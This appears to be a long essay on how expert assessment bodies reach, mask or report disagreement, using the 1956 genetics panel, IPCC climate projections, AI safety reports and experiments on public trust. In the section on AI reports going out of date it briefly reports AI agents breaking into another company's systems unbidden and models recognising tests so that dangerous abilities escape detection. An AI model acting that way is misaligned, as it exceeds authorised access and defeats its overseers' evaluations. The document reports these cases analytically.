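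## Does the search for agreement hide disagreement or bias the findings?

A US National Academy of Sciences panel that was studying genetic damage from radiation in early 1956 asked its members for separate estimates of the risk, but published only some of them. The United States was testing nuclear weapons in the open air at the time, fallout was settling on people far from the test sites, and the panel's conclusions became front-page news. Historians and critics have since read the panel's letters and transcripts, so we know unusually well what its members thought before they agreed on a text.

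### The 1956 genetics panel

The geneticists agreed that radiation causes mutations, that nearly all detectable mutations are harmful, and that the genetic damage rises in proportion to the total dose parents receive before they conceive a child. They thought no dose was harmless. They disagreed about how to measure the harm and how much to expect.

One way of measuring the harm came partly from H. J. Muller, a panel member who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering that X-rays cause mutations. A mutation that prevents every carrier from having children disappears at once, ending one family line. A mutation that reduces each carrier's chances of having children by 1% survives for about 100 generations, so it also ends about one line (1% times 100). On this reasoning, the total harm depends on the number of new mutations and hardly at all on how severe each one is.

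According to *Of Epistemes and Insects*, a history of research on radiation risk, panel member James Crow later recalled this as the main disagreement. Many members thought it misleading to equate human welfare with success in leaving descendants. Muller's method counts a mutation that kills an embryo before anyone knows of the pregnancy the same as one that leaves a child severely disabled. Members who disliked the method preferred to count children born with visible inherited defects.

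The panel's report used both methods, and they gave very different numbers. Both estimates assumed that everyone in the United States received 10 roentgens, about twice the dose a person gets from natural sources in 30 years. If every generation received this extra dose, the panel expected about 50,000 additional children with visible defects in the first generation. Using Muller's approach, it estimated that after a single such dose, people would pass about 5 million new mutant genes to the next generation.

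The figure of 5 million summarised calculations by six members. According to the published report, their best estimates were close together, and each thought the true number might be about ten times higher or lower. Calabrese (2017), in *LNTgate*, gives a different account based on the panel's papers. Nine geneticists had sent in estimates, and the chairman had asked Crow to collate them. Crow left out three, which were the lowest by Calabrese's analysis. The remaining six covered a 750-fold range, but the published text implied a hundredfold range. If the wider range were centred on 5 million, it would run from about 180,000 to about 137 million mutant genes in a generation of 200 million children.

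Crow had written to the chairman in March that the limits on their estimates were "so wide that the readers will, I believe, not have any confidence in them".

Calabrese, a toxicologist, has long opposed the view that radiation risk is proportional to dose at all levels. The ExxonMobil Foundation and the US Air Force have funded his research on the subject, though not this article. He accuses the panel of scientific misconduct, which others dispute. Crow may have had a legitimate reason for dropping three estimates, for instance if they were estimates of something slightly different. But then the report should have mentioned them, and his letter is good evidence that he was worried about how the spread would look.

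The panel disclosed some of its disagreement. It warned in its report that some geneticists found the count of mutant genes "not a very meaningful way" to look at the problem. It also admitted that the dose needed to double the natural mutation rate might be anywhere from 5 to 150 roentgens. A careful reader could tell that the geneticists were unsure, but not how unsure, and the panel repeatedly stressed that they had all reached the same basic conclusions. It recommended that people receive on average no more than 10 roentgens from man-made sources by age 30.

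### Was the panel wrong to present a united front?

John Beatty's *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006) examined the panel's deliberations. Miller's *When is consensus knowledge based?* summarises the two reasons Beatty found for hiding the disagreement. The geneticists feared that if they seemed divided, physicists would claim to be the real experts on radiation safety. They also believed that the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty.

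The panel's members may also have had a financial motive. The chairman, Warren Weaver, was an officer of the Rockefeller Foundation, which had long supported several of them. *Ethical Issues in the US 1956 National Academy of Sciences BEAR I* (Calabrese and Giordano, 2022) quotes him telling the panel that he would fight for "a very substantial amount of free support for genetics" if they ended up with a real case for it. He called his own remark dangerous. The published report called for substantially more money for genetics.

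Beatty objects that a united front of this kind misleads the public. Laypeople rely on a joint report because they assume that the experts examined the evidence and agreed. If the experts have only agreed to present a single view, readers will trust the report more than they should. They also lose the chance to decide how cautious to be while the experts are still unsure. Miller calls such an agreement a "non-cognitive consensus", one that people would probably have formed whether or not the agreed view was true.

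The geneticists could reply that the country needed a safety limit more than it needed a survey of their opinions. Fuerstein (2014), in *Democratic Consensus as an Essential Byproduct*, points out that some agreements are valuable whatever their content. It matters much more that all drivers keep to the same side of the road than which side they choose. A radiation limit is partly like this, because hospitals and reactor designers need a single number to work to. Even the three geneticists whose estimates Crow dropped presumably wanted people to avoid unnecessary X-rays. Publishing a 750-fold range would also have helped anyone who wanted to do nothing.

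This is a good reason to recommend a single limit, but not to leave out the estimates. The panel could have printed all nine and still recommended 10 roentgens. In 1980, the Academy's BEIR III report gave estimates from three competing models, and regulators still had figures to use. The choice of 10 roentgens over 5 or 50 also depended on how much harm each roentgen does, so anyone deciding whether the limit was worthwhile needed to know how little the panel knew about that harm. Fuerstein adds that people have a reason to doubt scientists' claims if the scientists changed them to present a unified front. The panel risked that doubt because of a belief about the public that it seems never to have tested.

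Many laypeople read a popular "Report to the Public" instead of the panel's own text. The Academy released it on 12 June 1956 and sent it to public libraries across the country. Calabrese and Giordano found letters from 1960 in which four members of the panel, including Muller, complained that the panel had never approved this version. An editor from *Scientific American* had written it, and Weaver, a mathematician, had approved it in a hurry because the Academy wanted to publish on the same day as a British report on the subject.

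The popular report stated that human mutations with observable effects "are believed to be universally harmful". The panel's own text said only that they were harmful in the vast majority of cases. Muller thought the popular wording was an unpardonable overstatement. He had warned about radiation for years and had no wish to play down the danger, so his complaint is more convincing than Calabrese's would be.

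The four wrote their letters only because an Academy staff member had copied sentences from the popular version into the draft of a new report. Calabrese and Giordano found no sign that any of the four had publicly corrected the original. Readers who went to a library for the experts' view therefore read a text that most of those experts had not seen before publication.

### "The side of least drama"

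If Calabrese is right about which estimates Crow dropped, the panel's search for agreement made radiation look more dangerous. Critics of climate science often accuse the IPCC of a similar bias towards alarm. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to err in the opposite direction, "on the side of least drama".

They compared earlier IPCC projections with what had happened since. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year on average, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic summer sea ice had shrunk faster than the climate models simulated. The IPCC's projections also left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

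Other projections had done better. Temperatures since 1990 were within the range the IPCC gave in 2001, and its conclusions about hurricanes were close to those of a separate group of specialists whose opinions varied widely. Brysse and colleagues also cite a 2008 comparison by Roger Pielke, the critic who later accused the Academies of hiding the authorship of their climate chapter. Pielke found that the IPCC's first report had overestimated warming, while later ones were roughly right. He also found that the sea had risen more than two of the three earlier reports forecast. Pielke would not be expected to favour critics who think the IPCC is too cautious, so his sea-level figures are useful support for their view.

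Brysse and colleagues attribute the pattern to values scientists learn in training. Researchers admire restraint and distrust emotion, so they demand more evidence for a shocking conclusion than for a dull one. Standard statistical practice also guards more strictly against reporting an effect that does not exist than against missing one that does. This is sensible in a laboratory, where a missed discovery can be made later, but riskier when the missed effect is a hazard such as a flood.

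Scientists have also seen colleagues criticised for raising a false alarm. In February 1992 NASA researchers found chemicals over the Arctic that could destroy a lot of ozone once the sun returned, and they warned that a hole in the ozone layer might open that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared that year, though one did form in 2011. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf for ideological reasons, and a NASA spokesman promised no further press release until the agency had "a complete story to tell".

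Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse and colleagues that scientists often expected a worse future climate than IPCC reports projected. If so, the IPCC's authors were doing what the geneticists did in 1956, but in the other direction. Neil Harris, who contributed to two IPCC assessments, also thought that each report underemphasized the more extreme possibilities. These are two people's recollections, though, and nobody has compared authors' private estimates with the published ones.

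The climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2019) was unconvinced, arguing that the examples instead show a bias toward quantitative over qualitative reasoning. An author who trusts only what a model can calculate will leave out whatever the model can't handle. That understates the danger when the missing process makes things worse, as with permafrost, but would overstate it if the process made things better.

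The evidence is also weaker than the number of examples suggests, because the projections are not all independent. Sea level rises as the oceans warm and expand and as melting ice adds water, so a single mistake about the oceans or ice sheets can make several projections too low. If the IPCC had no bias, five independent projections would all be too low about 3% of the time, so that result would be fairly strong grounds for suspicion. Related projections would all be too low more often. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that the studies they rely on overlap and cover only a small share of all climate projections.

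### Sea-level rise in 2007 and 2021

The IPCC's 2007 projection of sea-level rise is the best example in support of their view. If the West Antarctic ice sheet disintegrated, it would raise the sea by 3 to 6 metres, probably over several centuries or longer. In the years before the report, satellites and field studies showed parts of the ice sheet changing much faster than models simulated. Some specialists thought this might be a temporary fluctuation, but many others concluded that the models were missing something important about how ice flows into the sea.

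The authors considered several ways of dealing with this. They could have used the models anyway and warned readers about the flaws. They could have presented a range of rough estimates from simpler methods, but that research was only just appearing and had not been peer-reviewed. Or they could have described their own figures as a probable minimum.

In the end they calculated what they could, mainly the expansion of warming water and the melting of glaciers and of the ice sheets' surfaces. They assumed that ice would keep flowing into the sea at roughly its recent rate. They projected that sea level would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the end of the century, excluding any rapid acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets. They reported "no consensus" on the long-term future of Antarctica.

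The report did explain the omission, but numbers are repeated more widely than the warnings attached to them. In 2001 the top of the IPCC's range had been 0.88 metres. Someone who compared the two reports would have thought the outlook had improved, but scientists had become less sure about the most dangerous part of the problem. Shortly after the 2007 report, several scientists published estimates of up to 2 metres.

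Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues criticised the decision in *Science* later that year. They argued that the drive for consensus leads the IPCC to set aside the most important uncertainties, which are about whether the models include the right processes. They said governments already knew that scientists agreed on the basics and now needed a fuller account of what might go wrong. The critics wanted the IPCC to give more weight to observations, evidence from ancient climates and expert judgement alongside the models.

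Several of the 2007 authors later told Brysse and colleagues that they had made the best judgement possible with what they knew. That is a reasonable defence, because they would have had little justification for a guess of 2 metres, and a number that nobody can justify is not obviously better than no number. Nobody yet knows how high the sea will be in 2100. Oppenheimer also co-wrote the "least drama" paper, so its criticism of the 2007 decision is not independent of his.

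Still, the earlier report could easily have given 0.59 metres as the top of what its authors could calculate and set a higher, clearly labelled figure next to it. The IPCC did this in 2021. It projected a likely rise of 0.28 to 0.55 metres by 2100 if the world cut emissions very quickly, and 0.63 to 1.01 metres if emissions were very high. With very high emissions, it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150. It included this high-end outcome in the Summary for Policymakers, labelled it low confidence, and drew it as a separate dashed line on a graph.

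The high-end figure relied partly on a survey of ice specialists' judgements and partly on a disputed theory about how tall ice cliffs collapse. The IPCC had not reached a consensus on either, but it could still report the outcome without agreeing on how likely it was. An engineer designing a flood barrier to last a century can use that figure. "Low confidence" means that the IPCC does not trust the estimate much, so the true risk could be larger or smaller than it implies, but readers can easily mistake the term for "unlikely".

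### The Himalayan glaciers

The same 2007 assessment contained a mistake in the other direction. Its chapter on Asia said the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. The claim came from a report by the environmental group WWF, which had taken the date from a magazine article based on a scientist's remarks.

The chapter also stated that the Himalayan glaciers would probably shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035. These glaciers cover only a small fraction of 500,000 square kilometres. A 1996 study had used those two figures for all glaciers outside the polar regions and given the year as 2350. The two years contain the same digits, so someone probably mixed up their order.

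Reviewers had a chance to catch the error, and the Japanese government asked how certain the claim was, but the authors left it in. It then attracted little attention for more than two years, partly because it was in the middle of a long regional chapter and not in the Summary for Policymakers.

After the error became public, the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of the world's science academies, to review how the IPCC worked. In August 2010 the council reported that the assessment process had been successful overall, but that the glacier chapter's authors had not dealt adequately with reviewers' comments. It wanted review editors to use their authority to make sure that authors addressed comments adequately and that the text reflected genuine controversies. It also asked the IPCC to identify unpublished and non-peer-reviewed sources more clearly.

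The council also found that Working Group II, which covers the effects of climate change, had given high confidence to statements that were too vague to test or had little evidence behind them. It recommended that authors explain how they arrived at their confidence ratings and give probabilities only where they had enough evidence. The IPCC issued new guidance on uncertainty within months.

The council also recommended limiting the chair to a single assessment and creating an executive committee that included people from outside the IPCC. The IPCC created the committee but filled it with its own officers.

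The glacier error and the sea-level omission had almost opposite causes. Many specialists debated the sea-level figures, and the number they could all defend left out the most alarming possibility. Too few specialists debated the glacier date, which would never have appeared if the drafters had needed many glaciologists to agree on it. But the same insistence on agreement might have made the sea-level omission worse.

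These cases therefore can't show that assessment bodies lean in one direction. The geneticists in 1956 had reasons to emphasise danger, while the sea-level authors in 2007 had reasons to avoid a number they might not be able to defend. Famous mistakes are also a poor sample, because people look for the ones that support their side. A fair test would list every projection in a report before checking any, then score them all. Pielke called for something like this in 2008, and Brysse and colleagues agreed that projections should be compared rigorously with what happens.

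The cases better support a narrower conclusion, that a group that must agree on a number tends to leave out the outlying estimates. The lowest estimates were left out in 1956, if Calabrese is right, and the highest in 2007. When the worst outcomes are also the least certain, as with ice sheets, these omissions will usually make a report understate the risk.

### How quickly findings about AI go out of date

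Some of the new research on ice sheets missed the deadline for the IPCC's 2007 report. Every assessment body needs a cutoff date for evidence, which usually excludes a few papers in climate science but can exclude a whole generation of systems in AI. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in February 2026 and used evidence published before December 2025.

Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete half-hour coding tasks, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. By December 2026, agents were often finishing day-long ones. Readers could have anticipated part of this increase from the report's longer trend, which suggests that task length doubles about every seven months. At that rate, half an hour grows to about an hour and 40 minutes in a year. That is well short of a day, but the trend was still a better guide than the half-hour figure alone.

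In February, Bengio and colleagues noted that leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. By July, the UN panel reported a score of 88% on a much harder set of problems. The February report was right about the direction of progress, but someone who read only that report would have underestimated how far the systems had come by July.

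The statement on cyberattacks became outdated in a different way. In February the report described criminals and groups linked to governments using AI tools to assist their attacks, so people were still choosing the targets. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, although nobody seems to have wanted them to attack the company. A reader of the February edition would have learned very little about this kind of incident.

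The break-in did not, however, prove the February report wrong about loss of control. The report's definition requires that regaining control be "extremely costly or impossible". Agents that enter another company's computers do not meet that definition if their operators can shut them down and repair the damage. The same applies to other break-ins by AI agents in 2026. They are evidence about AI systems' ability and opportunity to get past security, but weaker evidence about whether the systems will tend to act against people's wishes.

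While AI keeps improving, an old report will tend to understate what it can do, even if its authors lean towards neither caution nor alarm. The effect on estimates of risk is less clear, because developers also improve their safeguards and may have fixed a weakness that the report describes. The February edition also warned that, because models increasingly recognise tests, developers might fail to detect a dangerous ability before releasing a system. Some findings on what AI could safely do may therefore have been too reassuring even when they were published.

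Bengio's team has tried to deal with the delay by publishing short Key Updates between editions. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk. The second, in November, covered technical safeguards and how companies manage risk. Work on the first edition had ended in December 2024, so the updates gave readers newer information before the second edition came out the following February.

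These updates are a sensible remedy, and they suit AI better than the IPCC's practice of not correcting published reports to reflect newer evidence. But a short update can cover only a few subjects. It may report a jump in capabilities without covering whether the sceptics have changed their minds, which takes longer to establish than a test score. The full report also stays in circulation, so someone who finds the half-hour figure through a search engine needs a note beside it with the date of the evidence and a link to anything newer.

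## Do people understand and trust these reports?

Even a correct, current finding is of little use to laypeople who misread it or don't believe it. Psychologists have run many experiments on both problems, mostly with statements about climate change.

### What readers think "very likely" means

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and estimate the probability each one was meant to convey. About a quarter took "very likely", the IPCC's term for at least 90%, to mean less than 70%.

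The volunteers were in four groups. One group saw only the sentences, and another could also open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. The other two groups saw a range of numbers next to each term, and one of them saw ranges narrower than the IPCC's. The table helped a little, but numbers in the sentence helped more. When the sentences had no numbers, 53% of estimates were outside the IPCC's range for the term, compared with 41% when they did.

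Most of the errors were towards 50%. Without numbers in the text, the median reading of "very likely" was 86%, close to the intended range. The median for "very unlikely", which should mean less than 10%, was 33%. People who read the terms this way will underestimate likely dangers and overestimate unlikely ones, such as an abrupt change in ocean circulation this century. The experimenters may have caused some of the overestimation. They had turned some sentences into double negatives to get enough examples of "unlikely", so participants had to work out how probable it was that heat waves would not become more frequent.

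Budescu and other colleagues then ran a similar test in 24 countries and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses. In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, according to Budescu's 2016 paper for an IPCC meeting on communication, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*. Most took "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. The table shows how many estimates matched the IPCC's definitions.

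| Term | IPCC's meaning | Correct with a separate table of definitions | Correct with numbers beside the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 19% | 37% |

Printing the numbers roughly doubled the correct answers for the two extreme terms, and it would take the IPCC almost no effort. But nearly two-thirds of the estimates for "very likely" were still wrong when the sentence included the right range. Some participants may have given their own opinion of the claim instead of what the authors meant. The scoring is also strict, since it treats an answer of 85% as just as wrong as one of 40%.

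Budescu also wants the IPCC to change its definitions to fit how people already use the words. His team asked Americans what the terms meant to them in daily life and worked out new ranges from the answers. About 40% of British and Australian responses matched these ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's own. Changing the definitions would make new reports easier to understand, but "very likely" would then have a different meaning in a 2021 report than in its successor. O'Reilly's chapter *Uncertainty* identifies the IPCC's stylised wording as another barrier for lay readers. Adding a range after every term would make the sentences even harder to read.

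The problem may be worse for the International AI Safety Report, which uses the word "implausible" without defining it. If readers differ this much over officially defined terms, they probably differ at least as much over undefined ones. Budescu and colleagues warn of an "illusion of communication", in which people assume that everyone understands a word the same way.

### Does hearing about a consensus change minds?

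Anderson advised laypeople to find out whether experts agree and, if so, to accept what they say. Researchers have tested the shortcut of telling people directly that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening.

In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) randomly divided 10,527 people into three groups of about 3,500. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. A second also read that 88% of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis, and a control group read neither message. Beforehand, participants guessed on average that 85% of scientists agreed about human-caused climate change, and 72% of participants guessed too low.

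The researchers measured the effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of answers within the groups. The last column of the table expresses this as a percentage, assuming that the answers follow a bell curve. A figure of 50% means the message had no effect.

| What the 97% message changed | Effect (*d*) | Share of the control group scoring below the average reader of the message |
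|---|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that people are the main cause | 0.10 | 54% |
| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

People readily corrected their idea of what scientists think, but hardly changed their own views. The extra sentence about a crisis made no further difference to belief, worry or support for action.

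The participants were not typical of their countries. The researchers recruited largely through social media, 68% of participants had a degree, and the Lebanese sample was nine people. Educated city-dwellers are more likely to accept climate change already, so a message has less room to persuade them. Participants on the political right and those with little trust in climate scientists corrected their estimates more than others did, mainly because their first estimates were less accurate. This is encouraging because in Kahan's experiment people doubted the expertise of a scientist whose conclusion they disliked. People may find a whole profession harder to dismiss than one unfamiliar author.

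The same pattern appears on other subjects. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* pooled 43 experiments on climate change, vaccination and genetically modified food. The average effect, on a measure very similar to *d*, was 0.55 on people's estimates of the consensus and 0.12 on their belief in the facts.

#### The dispute over small effects

Supporters of these messages think the small direct effects are only part of the messages' influence. In *The Gateway Belief Model*, van der Linden and colleagues describe a chain in which people first learn that scientists agree, then change their own beliefs, and only then become more willing to support action. They tested the model on 6,301 Americans.

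A made-up example shows why the last step, a change in support for action, is hard to detect. Suppose a message raises people's estimate of the consensus by 0.47, as in the 27-country study, belief rises by a fifth of that, and support for action rises by two-fifths of the change in belief. Support then rises by 0.47 × 0.2 × 0.4, or about 0.04. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, researchers would need about 11,000 people in each group, roughly three times as many as Većkalov and colleagues had.

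Both sides could therefore be right, because the chain may exist but have very little effect. The later steps are also harder to establish than the first. People who think scientists agree may be more willing to support a carbon tax, but that could be because both opinions are common on the political left.

Another objection is that someone who has just read "97%" and is then asked how many scientists agree may simply repeat the number, or give the answer the experimenter seems to want. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* reanalyses the data on the 6,301 Americans and on 7,000 people from the 27-country study, and defends the view that people really correct their misperceptions. Memory is a poor explanation for the small changes in participants' own beliefs, because they had been given no answer to repeat when asked about those. A wish to please the experimenter could still explain the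 changes, since only a few people would need to respond this way to produce such a small effect.

It is also unclear how long the effects last. Većkalov and colleagues cite studies in which people still gave more accurate estimates days or weeks later, but full IPCC assessments are years apart. Repeating the message may help people remember it, but there is less to correct each time.

*Consensus Messaging Shifts Beliefs About Climate Change in a Field Experiment* (2026) tested the message outside the laboratory. Research assistants had short doorstep conversations about climate change with 158 Americans. The title reports a shift in beliefs, but the sample is small. If half the people heard the message, the two halves would have to differ by about 0.3 for the result to be statistically significant, which is three times the largest effect on belief in the 27-country study.

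An assessment body need not worry much about the weak effect on support for policy. A person can accept that people are warming the planet and still oppose a particular tax because of its cost. The IPCC's job is to inform people about the climate, so the effect on belief is the better measure of its success. A single sentence about consensus changes belief only slightly.

### The name of the source and the route through the press

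Most people hear about an assessment through news stories, which can convey a scientific consensus quite effectively if they mention it. Rode, Iqbal and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,048 people to read an article about climate change, the same article with a statement of scientific consensus added, the statement alone, or neither. The article with the added statement raised people's estimates of scientific agreement about as much as the statement alone did. Neither changed their other attitudes to climate change.

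Journalists may focus on the political conflict around a report rather than its findings. When the National Academies published their review of greenhouse gases in 2025, E&E News reported in its headline that they had backed the endangerment finding, "risking feud with Trump". A later headline was about a Republican investigation of the "partisan" review. Readers who saw only these headlines would have learned about the political dispute but not about the review's findings on rainfall or sea level rise.

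The consensus experiments also provide limited evidence about whether an institution's name adds credibility, because they usually attribute claims to a percentage of scientists rather than to the IPCC or an academy. *The credibility of scientific communication sources regarding climate change* tests the effect of the source more directly. Researchers gave a representative sample of Spaniards information about carbon dioxide emissions and varied whether it came from a business association, the government, an environmental group, an international body or a national research institute. People found the information more credible from some sources than from others.

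Orchinik and colleagues, in *Learning from and about scientists* (2024), studied a representative sample of 2,545 Americans and argue that people who hear about a consensus among climate scientists form a view of the scientists' credibility as well as of the climate. This may be reasonable, because people who had thought that climate scientists were always quarrelling have learned something about the profession.

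Scientists were the most trusted source of information on climate change, ahead of newspapers, friends and social media, in a survey of 8,400 people in Chile, Colombia, India, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam (Tandon, 2025, *Scientists are 'most trusted' source of climate information in global-south survey*). People who trusted climate scientists and paid attention to them also knew more about climate change. This link was about twice as strong as the one between knowledge and a college degree. But knowing more might also lead people to trust scientists.

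Trust in scientists does not help the IPCC with people who have never heard of it. This is presumably a bigger problem for the newer AI reports, but nobody seems to have published a survey of how many people have heard of the International AI Safety Report or the UN panel.

### McKenna's objection to Anderson

The philosopher Robin McKenna argues that the gap between expert consensus and public opinion is harder to close than Anderson supposes. Governments should base policy on the best science, but in a democracy they also need the public to accept it. If many people still reject the science, a government can try to persuade them, but some ways of persuading them would be undemocratic.

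In what McKenna calls "science marketing", communicators choose messages that will appeal to a particular audience. He thinks that careful, targeted marketing can leave the audience's ability to think for itself intact or even help to develop it, though many people regard science marketing as an attack on that ability.

*Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* (2026) sets out a plan to compare the effects of 20 messages on Americans, with a follow-up about a week later for the five that work best. The researchers chose the messages from over 100 proposals and had collected no data when they published the plan in April. One message corrects people's estimates of the scientific consensus. Another is a news article about how well old climate models predicted global warming. A third is a quiz called "Which Type of Climate Scientist Are You?",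 meant to make people feel that they share values with climate scientists.

The article about old models gives people a reason to trust climate scientists, because it describes a track record of the kind Goldman recommended. The quiz gives them no such reason, since it would work equally well for astrologers, and people who came to trust scientists because of it would be no better at telling good experts from bad ones. If the quiz works and the article does not, McKenna's worry will be a practical one for anyone who wants the public to believe an assessment. Marketing may also fail. In an earlier experiment mentioned in the plan, messages tailored to American conservatives did not change their trust in scientists.

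### What happens when scientists admit uncertainty?

Experiments have given little support to the belief that the public cannot cope with scientific uncertainty, at least when the uncertainty is about a number. The geneticists who hid their disagreements in 1956, before these experiments, held that belief.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles and colleagues combined four experiments. Some people saw a plain figure, and others saw the same figure with a numerical range or a verbal warning that it was uncertain. The range reduced trust in the figure only slightly (*d* = 0.15), while the average reduction for ranges and verbal warnings together was 0.34. Verbal warnings also made people feel much more uncertain than ranges did (0.88 compared with 0.43). This is another reason for the IPCC to state its uncertainty in numbers.

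Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, showed COVID-19 statistics to 10,519 people. Giving a range may have slightly lowered trust in the statistic but had no effect on trust in the source. That is roughly how a sensible reader should react, since an uncertain number deserves less trust than an exact one, but its source doesn't deserve less trust for admitting the uncertainty.

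This result is typical. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Twenty-three of the 28 showed no clear effect, and the result was the same in the seven studies without major flaws in their methods. However, most of the studies used invented communicators, so the finding may not apply to the IPCC, which many people already have strong feelings about.

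Those feelings may affect how people respond to stated uncertainty. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that people dislike hedging about evidence that supports what they already believe. Someone who already fears AI might therefore trust a report on its dangers less if the writers admitted doubts, while a sceptic might trust it more. If so, a study could find no effect on the public as a whole because these opposite reactions cancel out.

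Admitting uncertainty may also protect trust in a source that later revises its claims. The review *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment by Batteux and colleagues in which people heard a government representative describe a vaccine's effectiveness, then learned that the vaccine worked less well than they had been told. Trust in the representative fell, but less among people who had heard at the start that the figure was uncertain. Assessment bodies could benefit in the same way when they revise their findings.

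### What happens when scientists disagree?

Readers react worse to disagreement between scientists than to uncertainty that scientists agree on. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covered 48 experiments and found that most of the harmful effects, such as lower credibility, came from messages that scientists disagree. *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics* (Gustafson and Rice, 2019), an earlier experiment with 2,247 Americans, suggests that the harm is usually small. Most of the four kinds of uncertainty it tested made little difference, but news of disagreement had a small negative effect when the subject was climate change.

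*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes an experiment that compared disagreement among experts with uncertainty they all acknowledged. Some people read that half the experts thought studies had linked aluminium to Alzheimer's disease and the other half denied it. Others read that all the experts agreed the matter was uncertain. Both versions leave a reader equally unsure about aluminium, but people trusted the source less when the experts disagreed.

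Trust may also depend on who raises the doubts. The same review describes a study by Jensen in which readers trusted scientists and journalists more when the scientists pointed out the limits of their own research. Jensen and colleagues later found almost the reverse in an experiment in which participants trusted the medical profession more when unaffiliated researchers raised the doubts.

These experiments are relevant to Beatty and Moore's view that a joint report deserves more respect if a minority openly disagrees but says it had a fair hearing. They do not test it directly, because the experts in them contradict one another without having tried to write anything together. Readers of the aluminium story, for example, had no reason to think that either half of the experts had listened to the other.

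Researchers could test this directly and fairly easily by giving three groups different versions of the same committee report. The first version would be unanimous, the second would include a signed dissent by a member who said that colleagues had considered the objection carefully, and the third would include a dissent by a member who said they had ignored it. If readers think as Beatty and Moore recommend, they should trust the second version more than the third, and perhaps more than the first. If they don't, Beatty and Moore could still be right about what readers ought to think, but a committee would lose trust by publishing its dissents.

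The indirect evidence is mixed. The megastudy's plan cites a study in which people saw scientists as more expert when they presented both sides of an argument. But Većkalov and colleagues cite research suggesting that even a little dissent can weaken a message about consensus, and they suspect that this is partly why the 88% figure did not persuade people any further. Dellsén argued that a few dissenters should often make laypeople more confident, but ordinary readers seem to take dissent as a sign that the matter is less settled.

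### Messages about AI

Researchers have only begun to run experiments like these about AI, and the recent ones provide little evidence on how people respond to expert disagreement over its risks. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) is the most similar to the climate studies. In two experiments, telling people about a scientific consensus indirectly increased their support for AI research, through more favourable beliefs and more hope. But the messages were about the benefits of AI, and consensus is easier to find on those than on the chance of extinction.

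Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI's dangers on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public, and that people become more concerned when they hear about nearer harms, such as job loss or damage to their mental health. They compared kinds of danger, so their results don't show whether people's concern also depends on how many experts believe in each one.

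*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys taken before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that predicts an AI catastrophe. Eighty-nine people completed both surveys. Afterwards, their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause human extinction or severely disempower humanity was 70%. This was higher than Hinton's estimate, but his was for extinction alone. The study had no control group, and people who choose to attend such an event are not a representative sample of the public.

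The International AI Safety Report's wording on loss of control resembles the version of the aluminium story that people trusted less. The report could put more emphasis on the fact that neither camp has an accepted way to measure the risk. That would be just as accurate, and researchers could test whether it helps by showing both wordings to a few thousand people.

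## What should a layperson believe when a report records a split?

A reader can understand a report and still not know what to believe when its experts disagree. Suppose a report describes two camps of experts on some catastrophe. The worried camp puts the chance of it happening this century at 10%, and the sceptical camp puts it at 0.1%. A reader with no training in the subject wants to know how likely the catastrophe is and whether to support spending public money to prevent it.

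### Suspending judgement

Anderson advised laypeople to suspend judgement until the experts reach a consensus. This advice is less helpful to a voter or a minister than to a reader who is only curious, because putting off a decision often has the same effect as siding with the sceptics. If a town waits for hydrologists to agree before it builds a flood wall, it has no more protection in the meantime than if it had decided it would never flood.

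A reader can reasonably suspend judgement between the two camps' estimates, 0.1% and 10%, and still be fairly sure that the chance isn't 50%. Treating the odds as even would mean adopting a probability five times as high as the worried camp's.

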